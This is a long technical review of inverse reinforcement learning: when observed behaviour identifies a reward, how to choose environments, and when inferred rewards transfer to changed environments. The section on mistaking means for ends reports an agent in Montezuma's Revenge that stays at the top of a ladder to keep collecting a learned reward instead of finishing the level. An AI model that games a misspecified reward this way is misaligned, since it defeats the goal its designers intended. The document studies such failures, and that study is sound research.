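Two environments can also settle the reward together when neither would alone. Suppose cells 1 and 2 form the top row, and the agent in the second environment must change rows at every step but can choose either cell in the other row. A bonus for a whole row is then hidden in that environment. A change hidden in the first environment must be equal on cells 1 and 3 and on cells 2 and 4, and a change hidden in the second must be equal within each row, so a change hidden in both must be the same in all four cells.

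State-action rewards require more variation. A second discount factor reduces the free numbers in the original grid from four to two, and further discount factors can't remove the bonuses for the diagonals. If the discount factor stays the same and the wall blocks only the move from cell 1 to cell 4, three numbers remain free. The blocked move lets the observer compare its old destination, cell 4, with its new one, cell 1, but gives no other comparison. Two more walls, blocking the moves from cell 2 to cell 1 and from cell 3 to cell 2, would connect all the cells and leave only the constant. (This assumes that the agent receives the same immediate reward for attempting a move whether or not the wall stops it.)

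Cao and colleagues study a class of continuous problems in which the state and action are single numbers, the next state depends linearly on both with Gaussian noise, and the reward is quadratic. In these problems, watching the agent under two different discount factors determines the reward up to a constant, as long as the action affects the state.

### If the agent is exactly optimal

The behaviour of an exactly optimal agent only places inequalities on its reward, so watching it in two environments rarely settles the reward. Amin and Singh, who assume that rewards depend only on the state, divide the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability is the part no experiment can remove, because adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change which behaviour is optimal, and a zero reward makes every behaviour optimal. Experimental unidentifiability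 is whatever else a given experiment leaves open, and further experiments can reduce it.

Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a cell x. It may value only x, or it may also value another cell y a little and pass through y when this doesn't lengthen the path. Watching the agent in a maze with different walls can show that it does value y. A third maze can show how much, for instance if the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

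Amin and Singh first suppose that the observer can create any transitions at all. Their procedure has two stages:

1. **Find the best and worst states.** The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state forever or move to the other state in the pair, as in the two-state process. The agent's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst state.
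2. **Place the other states between them.** In each remaining state, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. If it stays, its reward there is at least $\alpha R_{\min} + (1-\alpha) R_{\max}$. If it gambles, the reward is at most that. The observer adjusts $\alpha$ for each state and repeats the test, halving the range of possible rewards each time.

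Suppose the worst state has reward 0, the best has reward 1, and the agent is in a state with reward 0.3. The agent accepts a gamble with an even chance of the best or worst state, so the observer knows that the current state's reward is at most 0.5. It refuses when the chance of the best state is 25%, which puts the reward between 0.25 and 0.5. Ten such tests narrow the range to less than a thousandth.

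For a process with $n$ states, the observer needs on the order of $\log(n/\epsilon)$ environments, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error after rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1. About 30 environments are enough for 1,000 states and an error of a thousandth. Even if the agent is exactly optimal, the observer never recovers the exact rewards this way, but can get as close to them as desired.

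Real experimenters can't send an agent to any state with any probability they like, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer who must choose from a fixed collection of environments. They measure progress by the volume of rewards that the observations have ruled out. Their greedy rule picks the environment that would rule out the most in the worst case, given what the observer already knows. It works well because an experiment never rules out more if the observer runs it later. If the best strategy could guarantee to rule out a certain volume with $N$ environments, the greedy rule comes within $\epsilon$ of that volume with $N\ln(V/\epsilon)$ environments, where $V$ is the initial volume.

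In the simulations, the observer could build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best result from a single maze had an error of more than 5 in at least one cell. After 25 mazes, an approximate version of the greedy rule reduced the largest error to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The approximate greedy rule needed 16 mazes to match that random method's final result.

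### If the observer doesn't choose the tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a learner that acts for a person in a series of tasks. The person's reward in each task is the sum of a known task reward and an unknown personal reward that never changes. For a self-driving car, the task might be to park, and the personal reward might include courtesy to other drivers, such as not boxing in their cars.

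If the learner can choose the tasks, it can measure the person's unknown reward by adding a known task reward to it. In each state, the person can stay or move permanently to a reference state with a total reward of zero. Staying shows that the personal reward plus the task reward is at least zero. By adjusting the task reward in every state at once, the learner finds the personal reward, up to an additive constant, to within $\epsilon$ after about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ tasks, however many states there are. This determines the scale even though the person is exactly optimal, because doubling the personal reward but not the task reward would change the person's choices in some tasks.

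Usually the learner can't choose its tasks. For this case, Amin and colleagues ask how often it will make a mistake, which they define as proposing a policy that is worse for the person than the best one by more than $\epsilon$. After each mistake, the person demonstrates the right behaviour. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the rewards it still considers possible, and always acts on the reward at the centre. Each mistake rules out the half of the ellipsoid on one side of a plane through the centre, and the learner replaces the ellipsoid with the smallest one that contains the other half.

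The number of mistakes is at most

$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of unknown rewards after fixing the reference state's reward. In the four-cell grid, $d$ is 3. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the tolerance is 0.1 per step, the learner makes at most about 100 mistakes, even if someone picks the tasks to trip it up. No algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes of the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ in the worst case.

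A learner can satisfy this bound without finding the reward. If every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration and learn nothing more. Amin and colleagues prove that once no possible task could cause another mistake, the reward at the centre is within $\epsilon$ of the true one. But a learner that can't choose its tasks can't guarantee that it will reach this point.

They also consider a learner that can choose the task rewards but not the transitions. It can't detect any change to the reward that adds the same total to every policy. In the four-cell grid, the discounted time the agent spends on each diagonal depends only on where it starts, so no choice of task rewards would reveal a bonus for one diagonal.

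### Choosing environments for a randomising agent

Demonstrations are often hard to obtain even when the environment is easy to change. A robotics laboratory can alter the weight of an object quickly, but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) gives a method for deciding which environments to use. The observer has a fixed collection of environments with known transitions, and the entropy-regularised agent makes a fixed number of decisions in each. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the weights are unknown.

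For each environment, the method computes the matrix of second derivatives of the agent's optimal value with respect to the weights. This matrix measures how strongly the agent's behaviour would respond to a small change in the weights. As before, a change along a direction with zero curvature is hidden. If the curvature is small but not zero, the observer needs many demonstrations to detect the change.

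During a warm-up, the observer visits the environments in turn until the estimate of the reward is reliable. Before each later round, the algorithm compares each environment's matrix with the sum of the matrices from all the rounds so far, and chooses the environment that would add the most information in directions where the observer has little. It updates the estimate after each round.

Villin and colleagues measure success by how much long-run value, under the true reward, a policy loses when it is optimised for the estimated reward. After the warm-up, the largest loss in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the total number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many directions of the reward the environments can reveal together, but not on how many environments there are. The corresponding guarantee for taking turns gets worse as the number of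 environments grows, because the observer keeps returning to environments that reveal nothing new. An environment outside the collection can add a further loss from reward changes that can't be detected in any environment in the collection, and more demonstrations won't reduce it.

The experiments used processes with 20 states and 5 actions, in collections of 10 environments. Choosing among the environments made no difference when they all revealed the same information, and it helped most when some were much more distinctive than others. The table shows the largest loss over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations in such a collection.

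| How the observer chose environments | Largest loss (multiplied by 100) |
|---|---|
| Most informative, without a warm-up | 12.6 |
| Most informative, after a warm-up | 13.6 |
| An earlier design method by Buening and colleagues | 16.5 |
| Each in turn | 19.6 |
| The same one every time | 24.4 |

The version without a warm-up did best, although the guarantee covers only the version with a warm-up. Villin and colleagues conclude that their warm-up is longer than necessary. In a collection of 100 mazes, the version without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns did with 100.

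It often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. An entropy-regularised agent in such an open maze moves at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward. An exactly optimal agent would be much less informative, because every action would be equally good, so it could choose any of them.

### When another player is part of the environment

In a game, the other players' policies are part of an agent's environment, because they help determine what its actions lead to. An observer who is also a player can therefore change the environment by playing differently.

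Suppose a poacher chooses each night between staying at home, which is worth 0, and visiting a site where a ranger patrols half the time. If the site is worth $g$ and meeting the ranger costs $c$, a visit is worth $g - 0.5c$ on average. The poacher's behaviour reveals this average but not $g$ and $c$ separately. A poacher with $g = 2$ and $c = 2$ behaves like one with $g = 6$ and $c = 10$. If the ranger starts patrolling every night, a visit becomes worth 0 to the first poacher and −4 to the second. Watching the poacher under two patrol frequencies would give both $g$ and $c$.

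In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (October 2026), Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi prove a general version of this for games in which one player commits to a policy and the other, who is entropy-regularised, responds to it. In some of these games, no single policy of the first player reveals enough about the second player's reward to choose a good strategy, even with unlimited data. Their algorithm varies the first player's policy to gain information. The loss from acting on the inferred reward falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ interactions, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case.

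### What the observer has to assume and be able to change

All these methods require the reward to stay the same across environments. That assumption is easier to believe when one agent moves between environments than when the observer compares different agents, because people who differ in patience may well also differ in what they like.

Suppose the patient agent in the two-state process has the first reward in the earlier table and an agent with $\gamma = 0$ has the second. The patient agent stays in A 25% of the time and in B 50% of the time, while the other agent stays in A 12% of the time and in B 71% of the time. The same frequencies would occur if both agents had the second reward, so they pass the consistency check and the observer wrongly concludes that the patient agent likes being in A. More actions would add more checks, but some differences between the agents' rewards could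 still go unnoticed.

Even a single agent's reward can change if the new environment affects something the observer has left out of the state. A mouse that has to walk further in a larger maze may be hungrier when it finds the cheese. The agent must also have adapted to the new environment. A driver who keeps taking the old route for a week after a bridge closes isn't yet acting optimally, and an observer who assumes otherwise will wrongly conclude that the driver prefers detours.

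The observer must also be able to change the environment or wait for it to change. Rolland and colleagues suggest that a changing economy could provide the variation, if the same people keep adapting to it. But the necessary change may never happen, as with the Danish tax on new cars. Experimenters can move walls in a maze or change the friction in a simulator more easily than they can make someone less patient. They can imitate impatience, though, by ending the task at random. If the agent knows that every step has a 10% chance of being the last, and that it gets no reward after the end, its effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.81.

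## When does the remaining ambiguity spoil predictions in a new environment?

The ambiguity does not affect predictions of behaviour if the environment stays the same. A reward fits only if it produces the observed policy under the known transitions, so every fitting reward leads to the same prediction as the true one. The ambiguity can cause errors when the observer uses the reward for something else, such as predicting behaviour in a new environment.

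Skalse and colleagues give a general test. Let $f(R)$ be the data that an agent with reward $R$ would produce, and let $g(R)$ be whatever the observer wants to compute from the reward. The data are sufficient for that use if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for all pairs of rewards. The use then tolerates the ambiguity in the data, because rewards that the observer can't tell apart all lead to the same answer. The table applies the test to the two demonstrators, assuming that the exactly optimal one shows all its optimal actions.

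| Use of the inferred reward | After watching an exactly optimal agent | After watching a randomising agent |
|---|---|---|
| Act optimally in the same environment | Enough | Enough |
| Predict how often a randomising agent takes each action there | Not enough | Enough |
| Work out how much more one starting state is worth than another | Not enough | Not enough |
| Act optimally after the transitions change | Not enough in general | Not enough in general |

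An observer who doesn't know all the optimal actions can't rule out the zero reward, so watching an exactly optimal agent isn't enough even for the first use.

The same test applies to other kinds of data. Suppose a person ranks three outcomes without mistakes. Rewards of 0, 4 and 10 give the same ranking as rewards of 0, 6 and 10. The ranking is enough to choose among the three outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the person would prefer the middle one to an even gamble between the best and the worst. The gamble is worth 5, so the answer depends on whether the middle outcome is worth 4 or 6. Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones, for the same reason that a randomising agent reveals more than an optimal one.

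### One new move in the four-cell grid

In the four-cell grid with $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose the true reward is zero everywhere, but the observer infers a reward of +1 on cells 1 and 3 and −0.9 on cells 2 and 4. The two rewards differ by a hidden change, so the observer has no reason to doubt the inferred reward.

Now suppose there is a wall between cells 1 and 4, and an agent in cell 1 that walks into it stays there. Under the inferred reward, staying forever is again worth 10 and leaving for good only 1, so the observer predicts that an exactly optimal agent in cell 1 will never leave. The agent is actually still indifferent between staying and leaving. If the agent is entropy-regularised with $\lambda = 1$ and the wall blocks only moves from cell 1 to cell 4, the observer predicts that it will walk into the wall 83% of the time it is in cell 1, but it actually does so 50% of the time.

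When the true reward is zero, a planner loses nothing by relying on the wrong reward. But suppose the true reward is 1 in cells 2 and 4 and 0 in cells 1 and 3. Adding twice the same hidden change gives an inferred reward of 2 in cells 1 and 3 and −0.8 in cells 2 and 4, which fits the old grid as well as the true reward does. Starting in cell 1, a planner with this inferred reward walks into the wall forever. It expects to earn 20 but earns nothing, while the best policy leaves cell 1 at once and earns 4.74.

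A more drastic change to the grid can be harmless. Suppose the builders close the passage between cells 1 and 4, so that both actions in cell 1 lead to cell 2 and both actions in cell 4 lead to cell 3. Every move still changes the diagonal, so the bonus stays hidden and any fitting reward still gives correct predictions. Predictions can fail only when a change to the reward that was hidden in the old environment affects behaviour in the new one.

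### When the reward depends on the next state

Transition rewards allow a much worse failure. Let $P$ be the old transition probabilities and $\tilde P$ the new ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that the observer can take any reward that fits, redistribute it over next states without changing any average under $P$, and make the new average

$$\sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\, R(s,a,s')$$

equal any number at all, for every state and action where $\tilde P$ differs from $P$. The inferred reward is then completely arbitrary wherever the environment has changed.

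For one state and action, the old average reward gives one linear equation in the rewards for the possible next states, and the desired new average gives another. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so some choice of rewards satisfies both equations. Suppose an action led to two outcomes with equal probability and had an average reward of 5, and the first outcome now has a probability of 90%. Rewards of 123.75 and −113.75 keep the old average at 5 and make the new one 100.

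This is a worst case. If the environment changes only slightly, a limit on the size of rewards makes the problem much milder. For example, when the first outcome's probability rises from 50% to 51%, a new average of 100 requires rewards of 4,755 and −4,745. If the observer knows that both rewards lie between −10 and 10, the new average must be between 4.9 and 5.1. A limit helps less with moves that used to be impossible. Staying in cell 1 never happened in the old grid, so its transition reward can be anything within the limit.

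Since the Q-function leaves this redistribution open, nothing an observer could compute from it, including either demonstrator's policy, can guarantee transfer for transition rewards.

The theorem doesn't apply to state-action rewards, because they leave nothing to redistribute. For these rewards, the danger is averaged shaping, which can stop being harmless when the transitions change, as the broken switch example showed.

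### Predictions that don't require the true reward

Some predictions about changed circumstances, which economists call counterfactuals, are safe even though the reward isn't identifiable. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) studied which counterfactuals the data determine in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) lists their paper among several that address this question directly instead of first trying to identify the model.

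Any two rewards that fit a randomising agent differ by averaged shaping. Adding the same known amount to both rewards leaves their difference unchanged. If the transitions and the discount factor also stay the same, that difference is still averaged shaping, so both rewards predict the same new behaviour.

Take the agent that stays in A 25% of the time and in B 50% of the time, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$. If its reward for staying in B increases by 1, every state-action reward that fits its original behaviour predicts that it will stay in A 16% of the time and in B 82% of the time. The increase also raises the value of starting in A by 4.4 under each of these rewards, although the original value differs between them.

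Removing an action is also safe because the shaping terms for the remaining actions don't change. If the agent can no longer stay in A, every fitting reward predicts that it will stay in B 55% of the time.

Predicting the effect of a percentage change, by contrast, requires knowing the original reward. The reward for staying in B ranges from −0.69 to 0.08 under the selection rules compared earlier, so doubling it would discourage the agent from staying there under one rule and encourage it under another.

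Changing the transitions is usually unsafe as well. Suppose the switch in A breaks, so that both actions leave the agent in A and differ only in their immediate rewards. The table shows how often the agent would choose "stay" in A under the five rewards from that comparison, all of which fit its old behaviour perfectly.

| Rule for choosing the reward | Chooses "stay" in A after the switch breaks |
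|---|---|
| Both values are zero | 25% |
| Switching earns zero | 29% |
| Staying earns zero | less than 0.1% |
| Rewards in each state average zero | 23% |
| Smallest sum of squares | 28% |

A forecast of how people will respond to a tax is therefore more reliable if the tax only adds a known amount to the cost of an action. If the tax also changes what happens next, for instance by making cars lose their resale value faster, the forecast depends on which reward the economist chose from those that fit the observed behaviour.

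### How different must two environments be?

An observer who has recovered the reward up to a constant can use it under any transitions, as long as the agent can't influence when its task ends. Watching two randomising agents in different environments can identify the reward to this degree, and the rank test for two environments shows when it does. But that test assumes the observer knows both policies exactly.

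Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly predictions can fail otherwise. Their example has two states and two actions, and agents earn 1 for each step in the second state. In the first environment, the next state is the first state with probability 75%, whatever the agent does. In the second environment that probability is 25%, except that one action in the first state raises it by a small amount $\beta$. The pair of environments passes the rank test for every $\beta$ above zero.

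Suppose the observer gets the sign of the reward wrong and infers −1 for the second state. Actions have no effect in the first environment, so the wrong reward fits the agent's behaviour perfectly there. In the second environment they have very little effect, so the agent's behaviour is almost optimal under the wrong reward, and with limited data the observer may not notice the error. But in a third environment, where the agent has real control over its next state, planning with the wrong reward loses about 4.81 in long-run value.

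Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use principal angles to measure how close a pair of environments is to failing the rank test. The hidden reward changes in each environment form a subspace, like a line or a plane through the origin. Principal angles generalise the angle between two lines to subspaces with more dimensions. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The first angle between two environments is always zero, because constant reward changes are hidden in both. The second is above zero exactly when the pair passes the rank test.

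With perfect data, the inferred reward can differ from the true one only by a change that lies in both subspaces. With imperfect data, the difference only has to lie near both. Two lines that cross at a small angle stay close together for a long way, so a difference can be near both lines and still be large. If both agents are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the inferred reward, then planning with it in any environment loses at most

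$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{C \sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\theta_2$ is the second principal angle and $C$ depends on the process and the form of the entropy bonus. Reducing the angle from 90 to 10 degrees makes this limit about 66 times larger.

The limit is far too loose to be a practical guarantee. For the usual entropy bonus it contains the factors $k^{2 + 1/(1-\gamma)}$ and $\exp\big(2R_{\max}/(\lambda(1-\gamma))\big)$, where $k$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = \lambda = 1$, their product is about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and leave open when they can be improved.

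Their simulations support the role of the angle. They inferred a reward from two agents, one in a grid with a north wind and the other in the same grid with an east wind, then tested it with a south wind and in a windless grid with the actions relabelled. With stronger winds, the two training environments differed more and the inferred reward transferred better. Villin and colleagues later used the same angles to generate some of the collections of environments on which they tested their method for actively choosing environments.

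Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give a guarantee for an observer who has watched only one agent. The reward then transfers approximately to environments whose largest principal angle from the original is small. They show that

$$\sin\theta_{\max} \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}}\;\lVert P - \tilde P\rVert,$$

so the angle is small if the transitions barely change. But the first factor is 9 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 99 when $\gamma = 0.99$. With a patient agent, this inequality is informative only for very small changes.

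Both guarantees require demonstrators who randomise their actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that similar results for exactly optimal demonstrators would need a more restricted class of rewards or special assumptions about the feasible set.

### Carrying estimation errors into the new environment

An observer who has chosen a reward must still estimate it from data, and errors in the estimate affect planning in the new environment. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study how to limit their effect. Their method determines the reward using an untested assumption about one policy's average reward in each state, so it can't help an observer who has chosen the wrong rule in the broken-switch example.

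The obvious approach is to estimate the reward from the old environment, then treat it as known and solve the Bellman equation for the new one. With limited data, the estimated values never satisfy the old Bellman equation exactly, and the error carries over into the reward used for the new environment.

Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. This in effect subtracts the distortion that the leftover error would cause in the new reward, so small leftover errors have no direct first-order effect on the new values. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities remain. With unlimited data, both approaches give the same answer.

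They tested both in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using "no treatment" as the action with a known reward. They used 2,500 episodes of expert behaviour from the old environment and 25,000 episodes of ordinary data from the new one. At the lowest level of randomness they tried, solving the equations together reduced the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the resulting policy's shortfall from the best possible performance fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. Value estimates can be badly wrong without changing which action looks best, so improving them is most useful to someone who needs the values themselves.

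### Learning a reward that survives a change

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to separate the reward from any shaping, so that the reward would transfer to a new environment. They compared a version whose reward term could depend on the action with one where it depended only on the state, the form supported by their decomposability theorem.

In the first test, a point moved through a small maze to a goal. It had to go left around a wall during training and right around it during testing. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. For each inferred reward, they trained a new policy in the changed environment. They also tried a policy copied directly from the demonstrations by generative adversarial imitation learning, which doesn't recover a reward. The table gives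 average true scores over five runs, and higher is better.

| What the researchers transferred | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| State-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| State-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Copied policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward, for comparison | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The state-action reward favoured the old route, which the new wall blocked, and training on it did no better in the maze than the copied policy. With the state-only reward, the point reached the goal and the ant learned to crawl on its hind legs, though it scored only about 41% as much as an ant trained on the true reward. Restricting the reward to states wasn't enough by itself, since an earlier adversarial method, which scored whole trajectories, failed in both tests with either kind of reward.

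Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can lower performance when the environment doesn't change. In a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, the state-action version scored 1,840 and the state-only version 892. A state-only reward can't penalise effort, for example, so it suits some tasks much better than others.

Later researchers had less success with the method. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report criticisms from other papers that it imitates poorly, that its rewards transfer poorly, and that its theory is unsatisfactory. They find that soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm with an entropy bonus, improves imitation but makes the recovered reward less suitable for transfer. They attribute this to the reward absorbing a term containing the logarithm of the learner's policy, which depends on the old environment.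 They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm without an entropy bonus and using soft actor-critic only in the new environment.

In their argument, the demonstrator has no entropy bonus but the learner does. If both have the same bonus, the extra term cancels, so the problem is a mismatch between the demonstrator and the observer's model of it. The right algorithm therefore depends on how the demonstrator behaves.

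Zhang and colleagues also replace Fu and colleagues' condition on the environment with the requirement that $\mathbf P - I$ have rank $n-1$, where $\mathbf P$ is the average of the transition matrices over the optimal policy's actions. The four-cell grid shows that this isn't sufficient. A randomising agent can get from any cell to any other, which gives $\mathbf P - I$ the required rank of 3, but the observer still can't detect a bonus for one diagonal. The observer's only evidence comes from comparing actions, and averaging over them removes those comparisons.

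### Mistaking means for ends

Someone may pass through the kitchen only to reach the garden. An observer who thinks they like being in the kitchen has mistaken an instrumental goal (a means to something else) for a terminal goal (something valued for its own sake). *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a slight mistake of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

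Their example has three states. The agent earns 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and a large reward $M$ at the terminal goal. An agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. There it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which always sends it back to the common state. The aim is to maximise the undiscounted average reward per step. The best policy always moves on, and the worst stays at the instrumental goal forever, earning −1 per step.

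Suppose the designer's reward function puts weight $1-\beta$ on the true reward and weight $\beta$ on the value of each state. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because the terminal goal is one step away. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed $\beta$ above zero, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, the best policy for this reward function is the worst policy for the true reward.

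With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step. The instrumental goal is worth 16.8 more than the common state, so a mixture with about 13% weight on value is enough to make the agent stay at the instrumental goal. With $M = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 1/1{,}000$, a weight of about 0.2% is enough.

Algorithms commonly learn rewards from people's comparisons of short pieces of behaviour, which can produce this mistake. The algorithm assumes that people judge only the rewards within each piece. If they also consider where each piece leaves the agent, the algorithm treats the value of the final state as a reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if every comparison is between two single moves from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states, the algorithm learns the value function itself, up to a constant.

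This failure happens without any change of environment, so ambiguity among the rewards that fit the behaviour can't be the cause. The learned reward doesn't fit the behaviour, since a person with that reward would stay at the instrumental goal. The mixture also differs from potential shaping, because it adds the value of a state without subtracting it when the agent leaves.

Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can cause the same failure in a new one. Suppose the observer watches someone in a version of the example where it is impossible to stay at the instrumental goal. The person has to move on to the terminal goal, so only the total of the two rewards affects behaviour. Rewards of −1 at the instrumental goal and 20 at the terminal goal fit the behaviour as well as rewards of 19 and 0. If staying later becomes possible, a planner who chose 19 and 0 will stay at the instrumental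 goal forever, expecting 19 per step but earning −1.

Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. It could keep collecting the learned reward there, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

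The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of reward and value. They expect trouble where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. In their example, the agent can stay at the instrumental goal because that state has a self-transition. An optional self-transition helps an observer tell means from ends, but it also allows an agent with the wrong reward to stay in that state.

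## What if the observer does not know the transitions or the discount factor?

Almost every result so far assumes that the observer knows the agent's discount factor and what the agent believes the transitions to be. Both assumptions are demanding. The observer can estimate the real transition probabilities by counting transitions, but the agent acts on its own beliefs about them, which may be wrong. The observer also can't read the discount factor directly from the agent's behaviour.

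### Reward, beliefs and patience together

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a randomising agent's policy gives $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, already too few to determine the $nk$ numbers in a state-action reward. The agent's beliefs about transitions add $nk(n-1)$ unknowns, since the $n$ probabilities for each state and action add up to 1. The discount factor adds one more.

| Process | Reward | Beliefs | Discount factor | Numbers the policy gives |
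|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state process | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Four-cell grid | 8 | 24 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 states, 10 actions | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1 | 900 |

Rawat and Rust use a similar count to explain why economists need further assumptions. A single policy can't rule out any beliefs about the transitions or any discount factor, because the formula for the rewards that fit a randomising agent works with any $P$ and $\gamma$. The reward $\lambda \log \pi$ fits the policy under every $P$ and $\gamma$, because it makes all states equally valuable, so it doesn't matter where the agent thinks its actions lead.

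An observer can therefore mistake a false belief for a preference. Suppose the agent in the two-state process earns 1 for each step begun in B, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, but wrongly believes that the switch in A fails half the time. It uses that switch 66% of the time instead of 71%. It also stays in B 79% of the time instead of 71%, because it thinks getting back would be hard. An observer who assumes that the agent understands the switch can explain this behaviour exactly by adding a penalty of 0.67 for using the switch in A. If the agent then learned that the switch always works, it would use the switch 71% of the time, but this observer would expect no change.

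Knowing the reward makes the problem easier. Suppose the observer knows all four rewards and knows that the agent is right about everything except perhaps the effect of switching in A. The log-odds are 0.67 for switching out of A and 1.34 for staying in B. Staying in B rather than leaving changes the agent's chance of being in B next by 100 percentage points. The log-odds in A are half as large, so the agent must think that switching out of A changes that chance by 50 points. The Bellman equation then gives the discount factor, but two observed probabilities are not enough to determine a third unknown.

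Rawat and Rust describe a real case in which the reward is reasonably clear, a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025) of where professional tennis players direct their serves. The state is the score within the game, the action is the direction of the serve, and the server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward known, an observer can use the players' choices to learn about how they think each direction affects their chances. But there are still more unknown beliefs than observed numbers, so Anderson and colleagues restrict the form the beliefs can take. One could assume, for example, that a given serve has the same chance of winning the point at every score.

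More often, economists assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs equal the actual transition probabilities. This assumption doesn't determine the discount factor. In the two-state process, an agent with a state-only reward and log-odds of 0.9 for leaving A might have $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward per step that is 1 higher in B than in A, or $\gamma = 0.5$ and a reward that is 1.8 higher. According to Rawat and Rust, Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that certain restrictions on the reward identify the discount factor under rational expectations, and Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that watching experts with different planning horizons can identify both the reward and the discount factor.

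### What optimal actions reveal about the transitions

The reverse problem is to determine how much optimal behaviour reveals about the transitions when the observer knows the reward. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) considers an observer who knows the discount factor and sees every optimal action in every state, for every possible reward of a given kind.

For state-action rewards, this is still not enough. Let $P_{s,a}$ be the row of next-state probabilities for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $e_s^{\mathsf T}$ be the row with 1 in the place of $s$ and 0 elsewhere. Batra proves that another transition structure $\tilde P$ gives the same optimal actions for every reward exactly when

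$$\tilde P_{s,a} = \Big(P_{s,a} + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\, e_s^{\mathsf T}(L - I)\Big)L^{-1}$$

for some invertible matrix $L$ whose rows each add up to 1. The resulting probabilities must also not be negative.

The proof uses rewards that make every action equally good under $P$. They have the form $v(s) - \gamma P_{s,a}v$, where the value function $v$ can be any function on the states. If $\tilde P$ gives the same optimal actions, all actions must tie there too, with some value function $w$. Every policy $\pi$ is then optimal in both processes, so

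$$(I - \gamma \tilde P^{\pi})\,w = (I - \gamma P^{\pi})\,v,$$

where $P^\pi$ contains the rows for the actions that $\pi$ takes. It follows that $w = Lv$, with one matrix $L$ that works for every policy, and reading this equation row by row gives the formula. The optimality gaps are also the same in both processes for every reward. An observer who sees only which actions are best, for all rewards, would therefore learn nothing more from seeing by how much they are best.

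Suppose that moves in the two-state process succeed 80% of the time, and that in a second process every action is 10 percentage points more likely to end in A. In the second process, staying in A and switching out of B succeed 90% of the time, and the other two moves succeed 70% of the time. The added probability is the same for every state and action, so it changes the value of both states by the same amount and never affects a choice. But the two processes lead to different predictions, because an agent that always heads for A spends 80% of its time there in the first and 90% in the second.

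When all the transition probabilities are positive, the structures that the observer can't tell apart form a family with $n(n-1)$ dimensions, while the set of all transition structures has $nk(n-1)$. In the example, two of the four probabilities stay free. With 100 states and 10 actions, 9,900 of the 99,000 do. The original two-state process, where every move succeeds, has no alternative, because any other choice of $L$ would require a probability below 0 or above 1.

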